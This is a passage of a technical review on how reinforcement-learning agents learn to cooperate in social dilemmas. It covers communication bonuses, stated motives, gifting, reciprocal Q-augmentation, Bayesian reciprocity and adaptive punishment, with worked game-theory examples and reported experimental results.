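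A longer journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), reports the same main findings: talk helps equally uncertain agents cooperate and lets better-informed agents exploit the others.

### Paying agents for messages that change behaviour

One way out of babbling is to reward an agent for having an effect on others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent broadcast a symbol at every step, which the other agents see at the next step. The sender *k* receives a bonus for its message *m*:

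$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j\mid m_k,s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of listener *j*'s actions after the message, and the second gives their average over all the messages *k* might have sent. *D*ₖₗ measures how much the two differ. Suppose a listener heads for the river with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after another, and the sender uses both equally often. The average is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the bonus is zero.

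The bonus trains only the part of the network that chooses messages, while the part that chooses actions learns from the agent's own game reward. Jaques and colleagues tested these agents in Clean Up and a harvest game against others that had the same channel but no bonus. Agents with the bonus learned faster and had a higher collective return for most of training. In Clean Up, the best setting trained the messages on the influence bonus alone. The researchers reported results from the best setting they found, on five random seeds, so luck may account for some of the gap.

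"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that influential messages must be useful to the listener, because the listener can ignore them and changes its actions only if that helps it earn more reward. The agents that were most influenced did tend to earn more. But the sender gets the same bonus for influencing the listener with a false message as with a true one, and a listener can benefit on average from a source that sometimes misleads it. The messages also don't necessarily express what the sender wants. In an earlier experiment without a message channel, one influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movement that apples had grown out of their sight.

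Garrido-Merchán adds that the bonus doesn't remove babbling. If the listener ignores every message, none of them influences it, so the sender has no reason to prefer an informative one. The bonus only makes learners more likely to find a better outcome. Experimenters should therefore treat it as a change to the training objective, not as evidence that selfish agents learn to communicate on their own.

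Testing whether agents are really communicating takes two measurements. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) describes agents whose messages strongly predicted their own moves but were of no use to their partners. A lower score after removing the channel doesn't prove that agents were communicating either, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped them learn.

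### Few direct tests of stated rewards

Few experiments directly test whether learners cooperate more when they can state their rewards. Cao and colleagues come closest, but their agents first had to invent a language. Röpke and colleagues had agents announce moves rather than rewards. Orzan and colleagues let agents reveal the value of *f*, but those agents had no private motives to disclose.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 addresses other questions. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), players can announce an intention to cooperate before deciding whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit a partner. In this evolutionary model, successful strategies spread through a population, and no agent learns from its own rewards. In the simulations in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), cheap talk could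 sustain cooperation despite random errors when players interacted only with their neighbours in a network.

Language models can tell each other what they want in ordinary language, without having to invent a code. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports on pairs of models that claim shares of a limited supply, where a round fails if their combined claims exceed the supply. In the most competitive setting, letting the models talk raised the share of rounds without such a failure from 22% to 70%, and joint efficiency from 18% to 63%. Two silent models can easily overclaim because neither knows what the other will ask for, so this result mainly shows that talk helps agents coordinate. It doesn't show that they were honest about their motives. The silent baseline also had only 32 rounds for each combination of settings.

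A direct test would train the same learners under three conditions: with no communication, with the experimenter truthfully revealing each agent's reward function to its partner, and with the agents free to state any reward function they like. If cooperation rose only when the experimenter revealed the rewards, the problem would be that the agents' own statements weren't credible. If it rose in neither of the last two conditions, knowing the partner's rewards wouldn't be enough in that game.

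### What makes a statement of motive believable

Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that repeated talk lets agents learn who is reliable, though how language models use long exchanges to advance their own goals remains largely unstudied. If a listener in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the sender first breaks a promise, then defects forever, a sender with a discount factor above 0.5 does better to keep its word. Cooperating would also be better for such a sender if there were no promises and the listener punished defection in the same way, so the promise is credible because of the punishment. Talk can still help the agents agree sooner on which pattern to follow.

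A listener can also check a stated motive against choices that would differ depending on the partner's real motive, like the offers of Stanley and colleagues. One such choice in a low-stakes round isn't conclusive, since a selfish partner might give something up to be trusted later.

Penalizing senders for each message doesn't necessarily help. If a listener cooperates only with senders it believes to be caring, being believed is worth 4 to a selfish sender that then defects, the difference between 5 and 1. It is worth nothing to a sender with λ = 0.6, which cooperates either way and values mutual cooperation and being exploited equally, at 3. A penalty would therefore drive away the honest sender first. Penalties reveal a motive only if they hurt the honest sender less, as having to give reward to the listener would.

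If an agent makes a commitment that its partner can see and that it can't undo, the partner doesn't have to trust it, but whether the partner cooperates still depends on the terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner defects against an agent that has committed to cooperate unconditionally, and the agent gets 0. If the agent instead commits to cooperate exactly when its partner does, the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

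The rules of a game can also give selfish agents a reason to be honest. If a strawberry worth 9 to one agent and 10 to the other simply goes to whoever states the higher value, both will exaggerate. In a second-price auction, which Garrido-Merchán uses as an example, the winner pays the value that the loser stated. If both agents tell the truth, the second wins and gains 1. If the first overstates its value to win, it pays 10 for something worth 9. Neither can gain by lying, but the auction, like a reward-sharing contract, needs a common currency and enforcement.

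## Testing against partners who do not return the concern

Where nobody can enforce a contract or an auction, an agent that cares about its partner has to protect itself, and games against its own copies can't show whether it does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player that always cooperates and a player that uses tit-for-tat both earn 3 per round against themselves. They differ only with other partners:

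| Rule | Earns against itself | Earns against a steady defector | Best reply of a patient selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | close to 1 | cooperate |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | defect |

The caring agents of Albarracin and colleagues were close to the top row. They cooperated with each other but earned almost nothing when paired with a selfish partner.

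Piche and colleagues call an agent robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once the evidence shows that its partner is uncooperative. This limits the agent's losses but doesn't necessarily change the partner's behavior. The larger language models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* cooperated with one another in every pairing and protected themselves against the small model that defected, but they didn't make it more cooperative. A full test therefore has to measure how well an agent does with copies of itself, how much it loses to a defector, and whether a selfish learner comes to cooperate with it.

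### An agent that can help or retaliate

The agent of Morri and colleagues can give weight to how its partner fares, although it never sees the partner's reward. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, starts with an ordinary Q-function, where *Q*(*a*, *b*) is the long-run value to the agent of playing *a* while its partner plays *b*. A separate model predicts the partner's reply to each action the agent might take. To estimate what an action is worth to the partner, the agent applies its own Q-function with the roles reversed:

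$$Q^{C}(a,b)=Q(a,b)+\alpha\,Q(\hat b(a),\,a)$$

Here *b̂*(*a*) is the predicted reply to *a*, and α is the weight on the partner. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a second function that rewards the agent for hurting its partner. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the first function and a hostile policy on the second.

The table applies both to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above, with α = 1 and the payoffs as Q-values:

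| Predicted reply | Plus sign: cooperate | Plus sign: defect | Minus sign: cooperate | Minus sign: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Defect | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

With the plus sign, the agent cooperates even when it is certain that its partner will defect. For these payoffs, this happens whenever α is above one third, or equivalently, whenever the concern weight λ is above 0.25.

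Reversing the roles is a form of projection, so it works only if the two agents have the same actions and similar interests. Their payoffs can still differ. In one test, the partner's payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4, and the agents learned to cooperate because both ranked the four outcomes in the same order.

Morri and colleagues first paired the cooperative version with itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only stable outcome is for both to name 2.

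The agents quickly reached the best possible total in all three games and stayed there. They did better than independent Q-learning, two versions of PPO, two versions of soft actor-critic (which the new agents build on), and QMIX, which trains agents on their joint reward. QMIX's failure in the prisoner's dilemma is odd, because a joint reward removes the dilemma. It probably reflects a training problem, so beating QMIX there is weak evidence for the new method.

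The cooperative version did much worse when its partner was a selfish PPO agent:

| Game | Cooperative agent earns | PPO partner earns | Total for two PPO agents | Total for switching agent and PPO | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent earned less than the 1 per round it could have earned by always defecting. If the PPO agent was never exploited, these averages mean that it exploited its partner in about three quarters of rounds. Yet the pair's total was 4.4, more than twice what two PPO agents earned, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would have counted this as a success.

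The switching agent in the table uses both policies. It starts with the cooperative one and keeps a running total *G* of how disappointing its partner has been:

$$G_t=\max\{0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t\}$$

At each step, δ is the value the agent would expect from a cooperative partner minus the value it got. The agent can't see its partner's policy, so it uses its own cooperative policy as the standard. When *G* passes a threshold, the agent follows its hostile policy for *K* steps, resets *G* to zero and goes back to cooperating.

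Suppose the agent's cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time. The agent then expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from a cooperative partner. A defection adds 2.85 to *G*, and each act of cooperation subtracts 0.15. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row trigger punishment, but 19 cooperative rounds cancel a single defection. A partner could therefore defect in one round out of 20 forever without triggering punishment.

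Against PPO in the prisoner's dilemma, the switching agent raised the total from 2 to 5.99. A round without mutual cooperation totals at least 2 less than one with it, so such rounds made up at most about 0.5% of play, and each agent must have earned close to 3. The result was the same whether the agent learned its two policies beforehand or while playing. Prior training mattered more in the traveler's dilemma, where the total was 19.3 with it and 16.8 without it. The 16.8 has a standard deviation of 2.9, so it is not clearly better than the 14 ± 4 of two PPO agents.

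Unlike PPO, a partner that always defects can't learn from punishment. Against such a partner, with the threshold above and *K* = 10, the switching agent would cooperate twice and retaliate ten times in every 12 rounds. It would average 0.83 per round, slightly less than the 1 it could get by always defecting.

### When punishment gets in the way

In CleanUp-Lite, where two agents share an orchard and a river, switching was less successful:

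| Pair | Total reward | Apples picked by the PPO agent | Dirt cleaned by the PPO agent | Zaps attempted by its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO agents | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 | – |
| Cooperative agent and PPO | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 | 31,000 ± 18,000 |
| Switching agent and PPO | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 | 60,000 ± 29,000 |

The switching agent's hostile policy relied heavily on zapping, which also reduces the agent's own supply of apples. Morri and colleagues conclude that retaliation helps less when the main problem is coordination. Another possible reason is that the agent compares its partner's actions with what it would have done itself. When it is best for one agent to clean while the other picks, the agent may mistake a partner doing the other job for a defector.

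The ranking is uncertain. If the errors are standard deviations over the five runs, the 95% intervals are about 12 to 24 for the cooperative agent's pair, 13.5 to 18.5 for the switching agent's pair and 8 to 20 for the PPO pair. The large advantage of switching in the prisoner's dilemma didn't carry over, but the experiment gives no firm evidence that unconditional concern is better here.

### Paying friendly partners

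A gentler response to an unfriendly partner is to stop giving it gifts. Gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, adds an action that gives another agent some reward. In the zero-sum form, the giver loses what the receiver gains. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) also describes a form in which each agent has a fixed gift budget for each episode. Gifts from this budget don't reduce the giver's reward, so an experimenter has to exclude them when comparing total rewards.

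Selfish agents have little reason to make zero-sum gifts. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that allowing such gifts in a one-shot game adds no new stable outcome in pure strategies, so it can't make mutual cooperation stable in a single prisoner's dilemma. Gifting did help selfish deep Q-learners reach the better outcome in coordination games such as the stag hunt, where that outcome is already stable but risky to try for.

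A gift can have more effect if it depends on the receiver's behaviour. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), one player pays another on condition that the other keeps to an agreed action. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1, and the cooperator loses 3. Any payment between 1 and 3 therefore leaves both better off than the defection would.

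Kong and colleagues' agents, called LASE, have no such agreement. Each one gives away part of its reward according to how friendly the others seem. To decide how much to give a partner, a LASE agent takes the value of what happened and subtracts the average value of everything the partner might have done. It divides this difference by the gap in value between the partner's best and worst possible actions, then by the number of other agents. It gives the partner that share of its current reward, or nothing if the result is negative.

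For two players in the prisoner's dilemma, the share is 1 − *p* when the partner cooperates, where *p* is the probability the agent had assigned to cooperation, and zero when the partner defects. The gift shrinks as cooperation becomes more predictable, so reliable cooperators lose their gifts and the temptation to defect returns.

This limits how far two LASE agents can cooperate. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, for which their simplified equations give a stable cooperation rate of 83%. In the experiment, both agents settled at about 93%, while ordinary selfish learners defected.

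The grid-world results, each over five runs, were:

| Game | Collective reward of LASE agents | Equality, LASE | Equality, agents trained on the group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | close to the maximum of 20 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Snowdrift | close to the maximum of 120 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Coin Game | well above selfish learners, below group-trained agents | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Clean Up | well above selfish learners, below group-trained agents | 0.80 | 0.50 |

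With eight agents in a larger Clean Up, LASE collected 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones. In the larger snowdrift game, LASE collected 233, only slightly more than the inequity-averse agents' 228.

Equality scores are hard to interpret without total rewards. Selfish agents scored 0.82 in Clean Up because each earned almost nothing. In the LASE run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but it received the most gifts. If the other three agents had earned the same amount and the cleaner had kept nothing, equality would have been 0.75, so the reported 0.80 probably includes gifts.

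Kong and colleagues tested how LASE treats different partners by putting one LASE agent into Clean Up with three agents that followed fixed rules. The LASE agent gave the most to the agent that always cleaned, less to one that moved at random, and the least to one that always went for apples. This fits the design's purpose but is a little surprising given the formula, which gives nothing for cooperation that the agent fully expects. The LASE agent may have kept giving to the cleaner because its predictions were imperfect.

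A second test replaced the partners that followed fixed rules with three selfish learners. The LASE agent's gifts led one of them to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples. When an agent trained on the group's reward took LASE's place, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

Modelling the partner contributed less to these results than the gifts did. When the researchers replaced LASE's predictions with the assumption that every action is equally likely, the agents learned somewhat more slowly but did nearly as well. The predictions mainly reduced how much the agents gave away to cooperate. Without them, the average gift weight in Clean Up rose from 0.35 to 0.46.

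### Caring about those who seem to care

An older design, the Adaptive Empathetic Learner in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy* (Chen and Wang, 2019), adjusts its concern for each partner. It gives each partner's reward a weight from −1 to 1, depending on how similar the two agents' recent rewards have been. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators earn the same, so each gives the other's reward full weight. A player that has been exploited for two rounds gives its partner's reward a weight of −1, counting the partner's gains as losses.

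Two of these learners soon cooperated with each other. A Q-learner paired with one of them eventually cooperated too, while two Q-learners mostly defected. These learners reacted more slowly when a cooperative partner began defecting than when a defector began cooperating. They also need to see everyone's rewards. Similar rewards are a poor sign of goodwill, since two players who always defect also earn the same.

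Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, base the weight on a belief about the partner's motives instead. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values an outcome at

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}R_j$$

where *R*ᵢ is its own payoff and *B*ᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to partner *j* having this same utility function. It cares about others to the extent that it believes they care on the same condition. The starting belief is 0.5, equivalent to a concern weight λ of one third between two players. Certainty raises λ to 0.5.

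Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if 3*B* is greater than 1, so *B* must be above one third. Each player also considers that the other might be selfish or unconditionally altruistic, with a probability of 0.25 each, and that any move has a 2.5% chance of being a mistake. Both are in fact Bayesian Reciprocators, but Bob begins with a mistake:

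| Move | Alice's belief that Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator | Bob's belief that Alice is one |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob keeps his money by mistake | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Alice keeps hers | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Bob gives | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Alice gives | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Alice's refusal makes Bob think better of her, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would have refused after what Bob did, whereas an altruist would have given anyway. Bob can infer this because he considers what Alice now believes about him. Otherwise, he would treat her refusal as selfishness and stop giving too.

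The test used a population of ten players. In each generation, a randomly chosen player copied another player's type, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and occasionally a player switched type at random. A generator created each game for two or three players, drawing a new number of options and new costs and benefits. No two games were the same, so a rule such as tit-for-tat couldn't apply.

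When the same players met for at least three games, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type, ahead of selfish and altruistic players. With nine games per pair, it stayed ahead until the error rate reached about 30%. It also spread when players met only once, if enough of their choices were visible to everyone. There it learned to recognise altruists faster, because it could see them helping selfish players.

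A separate tournament used only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rivals that included tit-for-tat, Pavlov, an extortion strategy and constant defection. Cooperation among the simpler rules broke down once errors exceeded 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator still outperformed its rivals at two to three times that error rate, and at benefit-to-cost ratios too low for the other cooperative rules.

These results show which types spread through a population in which no player learned its policy by reinforcement. The Bayesian Reciprocator's list of possible partners included every type in the tournament, so it never met one it couldn't recognise. Its selfish opponents maximised only the payoff of the current game. A selfish agent that plans ahead, like the strategic partner in the earlier example, might deceive it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the right behaviour without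 adopting it, but they didn't test the Bayesian Reciprocator against such an opponent.

A Bayesian Reciprocator gives no weight to its partner's payoff once it becomes certain that the partner is an unconditional altruist.

### Fines instead of concern

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses agents that have no concern for each other. Each agent first trains a network to find which of another agent's actions would most reduce the first agent's reward. It counts an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. The agent then punishes the other by reducing its reward, with larger reductions for more harmful actions, and gives up some of its own reward to do so.

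In a five-player public goods game, each player contributes 1 or nothing, and the total is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own 1, so it loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or δ exceeds 0.1. In the experiments, cooperation was complete at fines of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost as much as 1.4.

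The agent also keeps track of whether its fines work. It divides play into periods and reduces its probability of punishing by the share of past periods in which the other agent's defections failed to fall. Removing each part of the design in turn gave these collective rewards in self-play:

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
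| Always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 61 |

The adaptive part made a difference only against partners with fixed rules. In the top two rows it appears to add nothing, because all the agents soon learned to avoid fines and there was hardly anything to punish. Against a constant defector, the full design gradually stopped punishing, while the simpler version kept paying for fines that had no effect. Against a PPO agent, which could learn, fines reduced defection and then became rare.

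The rewards in the table exclude the fines. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that in peer punishment both the punisher and the punished player lose, and nobody receives what they lose. In the Coin Game, Tang and colleagues set both the fine and the punisher's loss at 1.1, so each full punishment removes 2.2 from the pair's total, whereas a zero-sum gift leaves the total unchanged.

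A selfish agent has no obvious reason to punish defectors, just as it has no obvious reason to care about others. Everyone benefits if defectors are deterred, but each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Standard learners that could choose to impose fines mostly failed to use them well. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a formula to determine when agents punish, just as LASE uses one to determine when they give.

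### What the agents have to see, and how they go wrong

| Design | Must observe | Largest group tested | Likely misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | full state of the game, partner's actions | 2 | treats a partner in a different role as a defector |
| LASE | its own view of the map, others' actions | 8 | gives nothing for cooperation it fully expects |
| Adaptive Empathetic Learner | everyone's rewards | 4 | treats equal payoffs as goodwill |
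| Bayesian Reciprocator | others' choices and the payoffs of every option | 10, in games of 2 or 3 | trusts a selfish partner that has reasons to cooperate for now |
| Adaptive punishment | its own view, actions of agents within it | 12 | treats any harm to itself as defection, gives up on stubborn defectors |

Only the Adaptive Empathetic Learner needs to see others' actual rewards, though the Bayesian Reciprocator knows the payoffs, which is nearly the same. Morri and colleagues say their agent has no access to its partner's policy, but one of their training formulas averages over that policy, so their method may need more information than they state. LASE and adaptive punishment also need a game in which agents can transfer or remove reward, and partners who take those changes in reward into account when they learn. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation and the Bayesian Reciprocator act only through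 the game's ordinary moves.

Group size matters most for retaliation. In a two-player game, defecting hurts only the partner being punished, but an agent that stops cleaning the river in a group of eight hurts everyone. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players for this reason. Gifts and fines, by contrast, can target one agent at a time. The Bayesian Reciprocator can also single out individuals in its games, but it has to track what each set of observers has seen in common. The number of sets can double with each additional player if players see different events.

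A mistaken punishment can lower both agents' payoffs if the partner also punishes. Suppose two switching agents use the settings from the earlier example, where two defections in a row trigger ten rounds of retaliation. If one agent wrongly starts to punish, its partner retaliates from the third round. The first agent returns to cooperation in round 11, but its partner is still punishing and defects twice more, so the first agent starts punishing again. Without another accident, they never return to mutual cooperation and average 1.33 per round instead of 3. Learned policies might escape this cycle, but Morri and colleagues report self-play only for the cooperative version and test the switching version only against PPO.

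LASE's mistakes do less damage because they only change the size of a gift, but they can be frequent. In the Coin Game, the weight on the partner averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so much of the variation had little to do with a stable judgement of the partner. Giving the agent its partner's actual view of the map cut the standard deviation to 0.05.

Like Alice and Bob, the Bayesian Reciprocator recovers well from mistaken actions, because both players see the same mistake and know that the other has seen it. It copes much less well when players misperceive actions. In one-shot games that everyone watched, selfish players took over once observers misread about 7.5% of actions. Each player assumed that the others had seen what it saw, so their beliefs diverged.

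*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes an agent that estimates how often its partner cooperates after cooperation and after defection, without inferring the partner's motives, and then cooperates at the same rates. Constant defectors can't invade a population of these agents, but unconditional cooperators can take it over, because two of the agents sometimes defect against each other while they are still learning, which lowers their payoffs. Defectors can then invade the cooperators.
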